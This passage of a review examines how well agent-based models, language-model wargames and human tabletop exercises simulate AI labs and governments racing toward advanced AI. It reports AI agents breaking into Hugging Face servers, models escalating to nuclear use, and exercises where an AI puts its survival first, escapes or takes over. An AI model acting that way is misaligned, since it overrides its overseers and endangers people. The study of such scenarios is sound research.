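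Among newer models, *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators as a fourth population, and *Trust or Check?* (2026) lets users check an AI system less often as they come to trust it. When users stop checking altogether, companies can shift growing risks onto them. But according to the review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), this literature still focuses largely on winner-takes-all races, which are only one way AI development could go.

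### Simulated labs and governments since 2025

Simulations with coded rules that include both AI companies and a government are rare. The fullest recent one is in *Beyond Private or Public* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025). Its companies decide how closed to keep their models, weighing current profit against future growth in users, technology and reputation. Its 2,000 users choose a model by quality, price, safety and popularity. The paper compares five policies: no intervention, subsidies for open models, a tax on harmful side effects, a 35% cap on market share, and a combination of measures. Each policy was simulated 100 times over 20 steps.

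The combination's social welfare score was 13.2% higher than with no intervention, with a 95% confidence interval for the score from 45,235 to 45,316. The interval's width is less than 0.2% of the score, so chance had little effect on the simulated result. This doesn't show whether real companies follow the rule. To connect the model to real companies, Zhang and Zhang rely on a "stylized calibration", which matches the direction and relative size of the main parameters to known facts. The simulated government's goal is to maximise welfare, but the comparison covers only five policies that the researchers wrote. It therefore shows how each policy would affect the simulated companies, but not which one a government would choose.

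Other recent simulations address the subject indirectly. *Neither Consent nor Property* (2025) simulates hospitals selling data to AI firms on a map of China made of 14,526 hexagonal cells, where enforcement in each place responds to the volume of trade there. Because real transaction records were lacking, it calibrates the agents' choices using a language model's answers. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates the Chinese and American economies after they adopt AI agents, but it studies their output rather than their governments' decisions.

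*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates firms that learn by trial and error how close to a legal limit they can go. When the rule is precise enough for a computer to check, 41.1% of conduct falls close to the limit, compared with 36.7% under an ambiguous rule. The simulated firms are not AI labs, but a six-week minimum for safety testing is also a precise rule, so Labs A and B might learn to test for exactly six weeks and to count the weeks generously.

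None of these models fits its rules to the recorded decisions of a frontier lab or a national government. *AGI multi-agent alignment simulation* has the closest cast, with four named labs and two states, but language models play the labs. Much of the other work is still at the proposal stage. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) proposes a laboratory in which regulators could try out policies on simulated firms. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance, but places its value "not in prediction" but in revealing side effects. Agent-based models have a longer history in economics, yet a review by Fagiolo, Moneta and Windrum, cited in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026), describes validation against real data as a central weakness.

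### The copying rule meets people

The experiment with anonymous pairs is a rare test of the race models. Fernández Domingos and Han adapted the copying model to their own game, with four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the opponent's last move after starting either safe or unsafe. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that such a model, at its main reference setting, predicts players will choose Unsafe 99.2% of the time at low risk, 98.0% at medium risk and 1.9% at high risk. Real players chose it 64%, 56% and 56% of the time.

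To match those figures, Fernández Domingos and Han had to lower *β* from 2 to 0.01 and let agents pick a random strategy more often. At *β* = 2, an agent that sees another earning 5 units more is almost certain to copy it. At 0.01, it copies an agent earning 20 units more only 55% of the time. A model with this much noise can reproduce the pattern, but the copying rule explains little of it.

One prediction did come before the data that tested it. Players in the early sessions often began with Unsafe and then reacted to their opponent, so the researchers revised the model. The new version implied clearer differences at lower risk, so they added the 10% group, which did behave less safely, by a modest third of a standard deviation or so. The experiment does not test copying itself, because each participant played only one race and had no successful players to imitate.

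### The forecasting record elsewhere

Schelling's model shows that mild preferences are enough to produce strong segregation, but nobody can score it as a forecast because it doesn't specify a city or date. It also can't show that mild preferences caused segregation in Chicago, where discrimination by landlords and lenders or differences in income could produce the same pattern.

Economists have tested how well agent-based models forecast. Poledna, Miess, Hommes and Rabitsch (2023), in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, represented the Austrian economy with an agent for every person and firm. They compared its forecasts, for periods whose data the models had not used, with those of the two standard kinds of model, one that extrapolates statistically from past data and one that assumes households and firms plan ahead. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024), a review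 of the field, judges the agent-based forecasts competitive with both. Wiese and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*, report that an extended version, applied to all 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, beat both Poledna and colleagues' model and a simple baseline that predicts each value from the one before, by a highly significant margin.

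This is the best record that agent-based simulation has, but the agents' rules may have contributed little to it. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) forecast the same economy about as accurately with very different agents and about 183,000 times less computation. Both models used the same kind of table, which records how much each of 64 industries buys from the others. The paper concludes that the accuracy comes from this table, not from the description of behaviour. The larger model's formula for how the central bank sets interest rates was among the features that did not seem to improve its forecasts of national output. The central bank was the only agent in that model comparable to a government deciding what to do about AI, so a good forecast of output gives little reason to trust the simulated official.

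In March 2020, Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London simulated individual people in households, schools and workplaces, and estimated that Covid-19 would kill 510,000 people in Great Britain if nobody changed their behaviour. People did change their behaviour, so the actual death toll cannot show whether the estimate was right. The team also simulated a government that imposed restrictions whenever intensive-care units admitted 100 Covid patients in a week and lifted them when weekly admissions fell below 50. Under this rule, restrictions were in force about two thirds of the time. England's real lockdowns instead came out of arguments between ministers, scientists and the Treasury, which the simulation did not include.

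The same detailed simulation needs 940 input parameters, according to *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code* (Edeling and colleagues, 2021). Nineteen of them accounted for most of the variation in the results, and uncertainty about those 19 could grow by up to 300% in the output. The model also fitted later data poorly.

Short-range epidemic forecasts did better. Cramer and colleagues (2022) scored 27 models of American Covid-19 deaths, most of them not agent-based, and found that two thirds beat a naive baseline. Errors twenty weeks ahead were three to five times as large as errors one week ahead, and over twenty weeks governments and the public have time to change what they do.

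### A climate policy that responds

Almost all climate models take emissions as an input, based on an assumption about policy. *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system* (Moore, Lacasse and colleagues, 2022) models the policy as well. Its model is not strictly agent-based, because it follows groups of people rather than individuals, but it is the nearest precedent for including a government that responds within an exercise about the long-term future.

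The simulated public consists of supporters, opponents and people who are neutral about climate policy. They drift towards the opinions around them, and unusual weather can change their minds, although each side tends to discount weather that contradicts its views. Policy is a single number, an effective carbon price, which rises or falls with the balance of opinion. A parameter for status quo bias sets how large a majority is needed to move the price. New laws then affect later policy, for example by creating an industry that lobbies for more of them or by prompting an established industry to oppose them. The price affects emissions, emissions affect the climate, and the resulting weather influences public opinion again. The policy part of the model represents the rich countries of the OECD, and the rest of the world follows them after a delay.

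Moore and colleagues used historical data to narrow the model's parameters, then ran it 100,000 times. The runs fell into five clusters, with average warming in 2100 between 1.8 °C and 3.6 °C. Public perception of climate change, the cost and effectiveness of clean technology, and the responsiveness of political institutions explained much of the difference. These results can't be checked for decades. The share of runs in a cluster is a probability only if the parameter ranges were right, and one important range allows past laws to make further laws either easier or harder to pass.

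A similar model of AI policy would be feasible. In it, people would notice lost jobs, scams and chatbots that harm children, their opinions would shift, and legislators would follow at a speed that depends on their institutions. The model would suit a slow process with millions of participants, such as a national law on AI, but it would not have produced the 29 September accord between a president and six company heads.

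### A handful of labs

Agent-based simulation works best when there are many agents, because individual quirks average out. If 100 safe developers each have an 88% chance of copying an unsafe rival, between 81 and 95 of them will nearly always do so. With three labs, the chance that all of them copy is 0.88³, or 68%, so at least one holds out about a third of the time. Whether one holds out may decide the race, but the simulation can only estimate how likely that is.

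The copying rule also assumes that there are earlier winners to copy. In Han and colleagues' model, developers race repeatedly and see who did well. In most models, the race to the most powerful AI has one prize and perhaps one disaster, so nobody can learn from a previous round. The rule is more plausible for smaller decisions that labs can imitate, such as how to release a model. But Anthropic had no successful rival to copy when it opened Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations only.

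The regulators in *Trust AI Regulation?* raise the same problem, because they improve by watching other regulators. The United States has only one Commerce Department, and its November 2026 rule on data centres abroad responded to a specific move by Chinese labs. Simulation is better suited to the businesses, users and hackers who take up a new model after its release, since there are enough of them for a rule about average behaviour to hold.

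## Can language models stand in for governments and labs?

The developers in Han and colleagues' simulation choose only between the strategies the modeller wrote down, so they could not have come up with Project Glasswing. A language model doesn't need such a list. If researchers give it a one-page briefing in which it runs an AI company whose newest model is extremely good at hacking, it may propose a limited release, a call to the White House or something nobody had considered, and it will explain its reasons in ordinary prose. Researchers can also run the same crisis a thousand times with a language model, which they could not do with a group of officials.

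A modeller who uses a language model to play a government or lab gives up an explicit decision rule. The model's behaviour comes from training on an enormous amount of text and then on its developer's corrections, and nobody can tell from that training how it will act as a president. Sometimes the training makes it refuse to play. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models. Several refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine played when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

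A language model can serve in an exercise as a player or as the adjudicator. Errors spread further from a bad adjudicator, which distorts the world every player responds to, than from a bad player, which misrepresents one government or lab. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 studies of AI in wargames and classified the games partly by how much freedom players and adjudicators have to improvise. Models are most appealing in games that give both a lot of freedom, because coded rules handle those games worst, but mistakes are also hardest to spot there.

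### The same race, with models as the labs

The AI race that Fernández Domingos and Han ran with paid volunteers offers the most direct comparison, because models can play exactly the same game. In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* set the first five rounds of 340 human players beside those of seven models, with 60 players for each model. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices and the piece of information that best predicted them. (A third Gemini model, left out here, fell between the other two.)

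| Player | Unsafe choices | Best predictor of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | How far ahead or behind it was |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Opponent's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Level of risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stood out |
| People | 56% | Opponent's last move |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Level of risk |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Level of risk |

GPT-5.4-nano comes within two points of the human average, but its choices depend little on what its opponent has just done. Claude Sonnet 5 reacts to its opponent much as people do but is far more cautious. An exercise designer who cared about how a race spreads would choose Claude Sonnet 5, even though GPT-5.4-nano is closer to the human average.

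The models also vary much less than people do. The researchers sorted the 760 players into eleven common patterns of play, though about one in eight fit none of them. People appeared in all eleven patterns, while three patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's players and two covered all of Claude Opus 5's. A simulation of fifty labs all run by Opus 5 would therefore contain roughly two kinds of lab.

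Mixing models is of limited help because the average depends heavily on which ones are included. All seven models average a little over 50%, close to the human figure, but without the three Gemini models the average drops to about 32%. Nobody has a principled way to decide which models to include.

Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. The human players' choices shifted far less between those levels. The model therefore behaves more like the calculating player in the theory than like the human players, and theorists can already work out what a calculating player does without a language model.

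More runs don't solve this. If Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite played another 6,000 races, the estimate would settle more firmly near 83%. League and Dawson (2026) stress in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that repeating an exercise with different people averages out some of their quirks, whereas every copy of a model has the same ones.

### Writing the character

Designers usually try to make a model more lifelike by describing the person it should play, but in one study such descriptions seemed to have no effect. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 107 national security experts, in 21 teams, advise the US president during a fictional crisis near the Taiwan Strait. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then simulated the same game, each writing the discussion of a six-person team and choosing its actions. The simulated players made short statements and hardly ever disagreed, even when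 the prompt told them to argue, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 took 13 about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 took eight. "About as often" means that the researchers found no statistically significant difference, and with only 21 human teams a real difference could easily escape them. The newer model also matched on fewer actions than the older one. One instruction had an alarming effect: when the briefing included the president's priorities, the last of which was to avoid escalating the crisis, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels. (The first priority was to protect American lives.)

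By 2026 the problem had reversed. *Humans Are More Diverse* gave the executive of each simulated company one of six attitudes to risk. Going from the most cautious attitude to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Human players' appetite for risk, by contrast, had not predicted how they raced.

A designer who tells a model that it is a cautious chief executive has therefore largely made the decision for it, even though the choice seems to arise during play and the model explains it at length.

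Models may also not follow the game they are playing very well. When the researchers audited a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. The audit did not cover the seven larger models, which may do much better. The small model's moves looked sensible, so a designer who read only the moves would not have noticed the problem.

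### Student teams and defence attachés

The race game has only two moves. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four richer exercises that American business students had played, about the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and a wildfire in the United States. Each student team played a government or organisation and picked one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. The models received the same briefings and menus.

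In the first round the models matched the students' choices between 25% of the time (Grok) and 54% (Gemini), but in the second round the range fell to between 16% and 33%. Picking at random from three to six options would match 17% to 33% of the time, so by the second round the models were doing about as well as chance. The range fell partly because the wildfire exercise, where agreement was highest, had only one round. Judging by the number of decisions, there also seems to have been about one student team per actor, so there is no way to tell how often a second team would have agreed with the first. If two student teams would match each other only half the time, a model could not be expected to do much better than 54%.

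The second round matters more for a scenario because actors then begin to respond to one another. The models' explanations were also strongly cooperative, with frequent appeals to stability and coordination, and contained little reasoning about how to gain an advantage over an opponent.

George Mason University's National Security Institute gave a language model a harder role, that of an adversary. In November 2025, fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries played against ChatGPT 4.0 as Russia. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform under naval escort had anchored near Svalbard, inside Norway's exclusive economic zone. The prompt assigned weights to Russian institutions, with the largest for the Putin regime, and penalised escalation based on the risk of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home.

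Wolfe (2026) reports in *Playing the Adversary* that the model playing Russia kept up a consistent campaign over five turns. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude and released staged footage of the boarding. It also invented a legal basis for Russia's presence, which led the allies to argue about how to answer a false but plausible claim, a result that a human team playing Russia would have been pleased with.

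Four outside experts on Russia found the model's choices too sensible. It never made a nuclear threat or tried a leader-to-leader back channel, and it escalated step by step, whereas Moscow has often swung between restraint and disproportionate force. Wolfe attributes this partly to the escalation penalty and partly to the model's training. The model also made factual errors. It offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland, and the Latvian attaché pointed out that the treaty it cited for a "Scientific Safety Zone" does not provide for one.

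The experts judged whether the behaviour was plausible, which is a weaker test than whether it was right, and no second group of attachés faced a Russia played by people for comparison. The scenario also involved a region and a style of conflict that have been written about extensively. A model playing the board of an AI company deciding on a pause has far less material to draw on.

### Where the escalation comes from

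Russia never mentioned its warheads in the attachés' exercise, but three months later *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reported a tournament in which models used nuclear weapons freely. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games, 18 against each other and three against copies of themselves. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. It chose the action from a ladder of 30 options ranging from total surrender to all-out nuclear war.

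According to *The Models Learned Escalation From Us* (2026), a commentary on Payne's study, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened a strategic strike in 76%. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

The models' results depended heavily on whether the scenario had a deadline. Claude won all six of its games against rivals without a deadline and two of six with one. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games and won six of eight with a deadline. Adding a deadline was enough to turn a passive leader into one prepared to use strategic nuclear weapons. The samples are small, but these results are a reason not to treat such a tournament as evidence of how anyone behaves in general.

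Payne attributes the escalation to the models themselves. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, trace it to the models' training text, which contains much more about coercion and deterrence than about de-escalation. League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that the game causes it.

The researchers had language models play two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. The models chose their own aims and wrote their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. The countries found ways to de-escalate, and did so again after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers then gave that side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, nuclear weapons were launched.

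League and Dawson played each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which difference from Payne's game mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying only whether the players choose their own goals and whether they pick moves from a menu. Wolfe's quiet Russia fits their suspicion, since its prompt penalised escalation, but Wolfe's game also used a different model and a different crisis. Until somebody runs the experiment, a figure like 95% can be read only as a result for one combination of model, prompt and game, not as the escalation rate of language models.

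Exercises about AI labs have the same weakness. If the briefing says that a lab's objective is to reach superintelligence first, the simulated lab will probably race, and the designer will learn nothing new about how labs behave. Real labs have several aims and argue about which matter most.

In a set of Napoleonic games, League and Dawson found that France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the state of the world in the game. The model was apparently repeating history. This makes it hard to check models against past decisions, because a model that gets the answer right may have memorized it.

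### Models as referees

An adjudicator needs no personality, so the job might suit a language model better. Epstein (2026) tested this in *Thumb on the scale*, using an exercise about the July 2026 incident in which AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The roles include the lab, the regulator, rival labs and the next generation of agents.

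In this exercise, a player who proposes an action also states its chance of success. A rulebook converts that chance into a target for a 20-sided die, so a claimed 60% gives a target of 9. It then adds the number of arguments for the action, minus the number against, to the roll. With two more arguments for than against, a roll of 10 becomes 12, and the action succeeds. Epstein took 378 actions from nine games, kept every die roll, and changed only the adjudicator. When Gemini 3.1 Pro set the target without the rulebook, it gave that action a target of 12 and no bonus, so the roll of 10 failed.

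The judges worked under wargaming's traditional methods. In the rigid method, rulings come only from the rulebook. In the semi-rigid method, a judge may adjust the rulebook's answer, and in the free method, the judge sets the target itself. Epstein also tried a panel of four models and used the median of their rulings. He had two of the judges rule on the same actions again to find out how much of the disagreement was noise.

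| Share of outcomes that changed | Semi-rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, ruling again | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling again | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| One model replaced by the other | 7.7% | 17.5% |

Under the free method, a model acting as judge disagreed with its own earlier rulings nearly as often as it disagreed with a rival company's model. The choice of method therefore matters more than the choice of model, though the choice of model is what most exercises report.

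A designer who checks only the overall success rate will miss these differences. The panel reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes rose by only eight because 24 outcomes changed from failure to success and 16 from success to failure.

Epstein wrote down four predictions before seeing any results. As he expected, the panel followed the players' claimed odds less closely than a single judge did. He also expected the panel to depend less on any one model, and removing a member changed few outcomes, but that is a gentler test than replacing a lone judge. Contrary to his third prediction, wide disagreement within the panel had no relation to which rulings were shaky (a correlation of 0.02). He could not test the fourth, that rulings would survive a player's rebuttal, because the scripted players could not respond. None of the four models ever used its option to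 say it was unsure.

The noise in the rulings affected some of the exercise's conclusions. In all nine games the actors adopted a condition on the release of future agents. This result rested on 190 rulings and held under every adjudicator, except in one game of one repeat run. The next generation of agents resumed its predecessors' work in six games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel. This finding rested on 15 rulings and changed every time a judge ruled again.

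Epstein's experiment measures consistency and has no correct answers to compare against. The rulebook gives the same verdict every time, but it accepts the player's own odds without checking them, so a player who overstates its chances would do well. The experiment covers one exercise, built by the project Epstein works for, and he recorded his predictions in internal notes instead of a public registry. Despite these limits, the advice to count the rulings behind each conclusion holds, and it applies equally to human umpires.

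### Forecasts and stress tests

Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever run a matrix wargame the way a professional does. In these games, players argue for their moves in words. The games exist to study how people decide, and people's decisions are shaped by grudges, favourites, a wish to survive and bad memory. The experts who found ChatGPT's portrayal of Russia too tidy made much the same complaint. The evidence so far supports Cohen about current models, but "ever" is a strong claim about a technology that has changed this fast.

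League and Dawson accept that games between models are weak evidence of how humans would fight a war. They argue that people may make future decisions with AI advisers, in which case the advisers' behaviour is worth studying for its own sake. That seems right, and it is likely to happen early at AI companies. This justifies studying what Claude or GPT would recommend to a chief executive, though what the chief executive would then do is a separate question.

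The best case for using models starts with cost, because games with people are expensive. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that the opening scenarios of these games tend to pull players towards the worst case. With models, a team can play hundreds of games in hours and change one thing at a time. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) does this to explore theories about why wars start, such as the effect of having more than two powers, but notes that its agents are not human decision-makers. If a small rule change transforms the outcome among models, that change is a good candidate for one of the few games a team can afford to run with people.

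None of these studies compared a model's choice with a decision that a real government or lab later made. Where they compared models with people, the agreement was partial, faded after the first round, or depended on which model the researchers picked. The results also changed with wording that should not have mattered. For now, the simulations can't be used as forecasts. If labs raced in 80% of simulated games, that would be no reason to put the chance of a real race at 80%, or even above half.

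The method is more useful as a stress test, because one good move is enough to expose a weakness. Suppose a legislature wants to try out the law requiring six weeks of safety testing. It could have several models play lab B a few hundred times and collect every way they find around the rule. If one of them moves its testing abroad, or renames the product so that the law no longer covers it, the drafters can judge for themselves whether a company might do the same, however rarely the models made that move. If none of them finds a loophole, the drafters learn much less, because the models may have missed one. When ChatGPT played Russia, for example, it never made a nuclear threat, so a plan that held up against it would still be untested against one.

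## What happens when people play the labs and governments?

Human players are slower and more expensive than language models, but their choices vary more, and some have held the jobs they play. Three series of AI exercises are documented well enough to compare. In Intelligence Rising, a game by academics in Britain and the United States, teams race towards advanced AI over a simulated decade or more. The group behind *AI 2027* runs an exercise that starts partway through that story and lets the players finish it. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, has officials and analysts act out an emergency meeting at the White House.

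### One turn of Intelligence Rising

The game Intelligence Rising grew out of a three-person role play in Oxford in 2017. The role play "did not end well", according to *Intelligence Rising* by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which helped to develop the game. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes the version played since 2020. Two teams play states, normally the United States and China, and two play technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each team has a budget and scores for soft, hard and cyber power. Each turn represents two years, and a game of about four hours often covers ten to fourteen years.

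Each turn, a team takes two policy actions, which it can word however it likes. It also divides its research capacity across a technology tree, a chart on which each advance unlocks later ones. One lane of the tree covers language and knowledge of the world, and the other covers learning by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The fourth and highest level contains radically transformative AI, the game's term for systems that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

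In a fictional turn based on the kinds of moves facilitators have seen, the US team offers more visas to AI researchers and sets up a safety institute. China invests in chip factories and secretly tries to break into Alphabet's network. Alphabet helps launch the safety institute and opens laboratories in Europe, but secretly puts nearly all of its research capacity into more powerful systems. Tencent pays for university scholarships and recruits through its video games.

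No team knows the others' moves until all four have committed. The facilitator, who is the adjudicator here, then resolves all the moves together. The visas and the new laboratories raise research capacity on the American side. For the break-in, the facilitator weighs China's cyber power against Alphabet's and rolls a die. If the break-in succeeds, the facilitator privately tells China's players what Alphabet has discovered and tells Alphabet's players nothing. Alphabet's new products also bring "concerns", harmful side effects that the designers have attached to certain advances. No team spent an action on addressing them, so global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10, goes down.

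A team that deploys radically transformative AI rolls to determine whether it is safe. Several teams often deploy on the same final turn. Each rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending. If each system had a hypothetical 70% chance of being safe, the game would end well 70% of the time with one deployment, 49% with two, and 34% with three.

For *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* (2025), a TIME reporter watched twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers play a scenario game in Paris. The US team blocked all chip exports to China, and the facilitator announced that this had raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. With human-level AI in reach, no team put anything into safety research that turn. One team later deployed a model without being sure it was safe, and the model escaped and eventually wiped out humanity. The facilitator,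 Ross Gruetzemacher, told TIME he hoped players would leave with a more visceral sense of how fast things can go wrong. This teaching aim is in tension with using the same game to find out what governments would do.

### Forty-three games from memory

Gruetzemacher and colleagues review 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk already. The other 38 were for existing groups, including four at AI companies, two at insurers, seven at think tanks or charities and seven on university courses. Most games had 8 to 12 players. In at least 39 games, some players worked in AI development or governance, or were training to.

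The evidence from these games comes largely from the memories of Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher, who designed the game, ran it and helped write the paper. After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form with a short narrative and a ranking of eleven themes, such as espionage and agreements between states, but only 17 forms exist. Alexander Saeri, the fourth author, who had not run any of the games, gave the facilitators their own forms to reread. Each facilitator then listed lessons separately, and Saeri led a session in which they grouped the lessons.

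Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses of this procedure. The three had also shared lessons for years, so the agreement between their lists is not independent confirmation. They mostly report how often something happened as "most games" or "quite a few games", which readers cannot convert into probabilities. Still, the patterns are specific enough to examine one at a time.

Players for the Chinese government and the Chinese company often sat at one table and planned together without being told to. American companies usually sided with Washington, but they wanted something in return, such as lighter regulation, and they deceived their government far more often than the Chinese company did. The players came mainly from Europe and North America, and many were much less comfortable playing China. The adjudicators also added to the contrast by making American teams pass extra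 checks to nationalise a company, which stood for opposition in Congress or a challenge in the courts. The facilitators' finding that nationalisation works in China and not in the West is therefore partly a result of their own rulings.

Companies spent much of the game persuading governments that AI safety mattered, but they put most of their research into capabilities. Near the end, they either skipped the safety work or tried to get governments to pay for it. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered a team about to deploy the option to wait, but no team ever waited because of safety concerns.

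That last result deserves more weight than the others because it occurred even though many of the players were worried about AI when they arrived. The rules may explain part of it. A player who waits on the final turn has no later turn in which to benefit, and a rival may deploy anyway. Some games included a pause before anyone reached the top of the tree, and those games often ended without catastrophe.

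Theft of model weights and research secrets was among the most common events in the exercises. The bloc with the most cyber power was surprisingly often not the one with the best AI, so a single theft on the last turn could change which bloc was ahead, when it was too late for teams that had neglected their security to fix it.

**Attacks by the runner-up.** In quite a few games, a bloc that saw its rival about to deploy transformative AI tried to stop it, usually with a cyberattack and sometimes with troops. In some games China blockaded or invaded Taiwan, which slowed American AI but did not stop it. The facilitators believe that a state will see a rival's transformative AI as a threat to its existence unless a treaty already guarantees that state's independence.

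Governments in the game were reactive. Ministers worked on disinformation and data protection while companies were already automating whole professions, and global stability had typically dropped to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and it gives each government only two actions for two years. Real governments can do more at once. The US government, for example, signed the White House Accord and introduced its new rule on chips in foreign data centres within eight weeks of each other.

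Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to build the final system together. When one did, the facilitator could ask each party in private whether it would comply or cheat, and told it how easy cheating would be, based on how much effort the parties had put into verification. Usually at least one cheated. Cooperation is similarly fragile in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms hold back only while they can see what the others are doing. The best endings followed years of trust-building and an agreement with strict verification, and even then a die roll normally decided whether the AI was safe.

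The American team was often preoccupied with elections and sometimes used its actions only to improve its party's chances of winning. Every second turn, a die roll decides an election, weighted by factors such as unemployment and foreign interference. A change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually broke earlier agreements. Gruetzemacher told Axios for *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) that changes of power in the United States affect the race a great deal. But the facilitators noticed that even American players struggled to switch from playing one party's president to playing the other's, which may account for some of the disruption.

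The games also made the facilitators more afraid of a war over AI and more willing to accept a Chinese victory, provided that Western states kept their independence. They became more willing to accept it partly because players portrayed Beijing as at least as careful about safety as Washington. Most of those players were Western, though, so their portrayal may not reflect how Beijing would act.

In 2019 the game's designers made AI progress faster than their own median estimates, to jolt the players, but by 2024 the faster pace had proved more accurate than those estimates. The game was less accurate about which companies would matter, because it featured giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, whereas start-ups led much of the real progress. By 2025, Axios reports, teams could play OpenAI or DeepSeek.

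### Picking up AI 2027 in the middle

According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the group has run its exercise more than 30 times, with 8 to 14 people playing for four hours each time. Players have included congressional staffers, journalists, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The exercise starts in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* story, when an American company has just built an AI that writes code better than any person and China has stolen a copy. The AI Futures Project chose this moment because it is the last one in the story that the group considers anywhere near predictable. The group expects no major government intervention before an AI can do a research engineer's job, and it expects no company to be secure enough to keep China out. The theft, the narrow American lead and governments' earlier inaction are therefore fixed before play begins. Players take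 over when the group expects governments to start considering extreme moves.

*AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an event notice from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes a game in which players act as the US government, the leadership of a leading AI company, its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs. This version of the story starts in January 2028, and half an hour of play covers one to three months. The facilitator plays everybody else, a role called "Reality", and rolls dice when the result of a contested move is uncertain. Players should do what their actor realistically would, whereas a team in Intelligence Rising also has victory conditions to meet.

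The AI researcher Steven Adler (2025) played the AI in a game of about a dozen people, one of whom represented the entire AI safety community. Dice decided the AI's values before the first round, producing a character that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity. Its abilities then grew at the pace described in *AI 2027*. Adler points out that a person cannot think of the plans a superintelligence would, so the humans in the game face a weaker opponent than they would in reality. Because dice set the AI's starting values regardless of the labs' earlier choices, the exercise also cannot show what a lab would have gained by doing more safety work before April 2027.

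One player wrote about two special versions they took part in. In one, the US executive was far more worried about AI, and more competent, than the players expect it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the other, the same was true of China, which regarded both a loss of control to AI and American dominance as unacceptable. The labs, Europe and the safety community behaved as people expect them to, and the AIs won easily.

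The player explains the reversal by what each country could offer. If talks fail, the United States probably wins the race and accepts some risk that its AI takes over. China therefore welcomes almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. A cautious China has nothing comparable to offer, because the United States has more computing power and more influence abroad. In the game, China could not even persuade economic partners such as Brazil to support its proposal, because they were afraid to oppose Washington. In game-theoretic terms, a state that is behind does not change the leader's payoffs by becoming more careful.

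That explanation is plausible, but it rests on one game of each kind. The AI's goals also came from a random draw, which in the second game produced a power-seeking AI with some ethical limits. The scenario began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time, though another participant thought China could have pushed much harder for an early deal. A few more runs of each version, all with the same AI, would show how much of the difference came from swapping the two governments.

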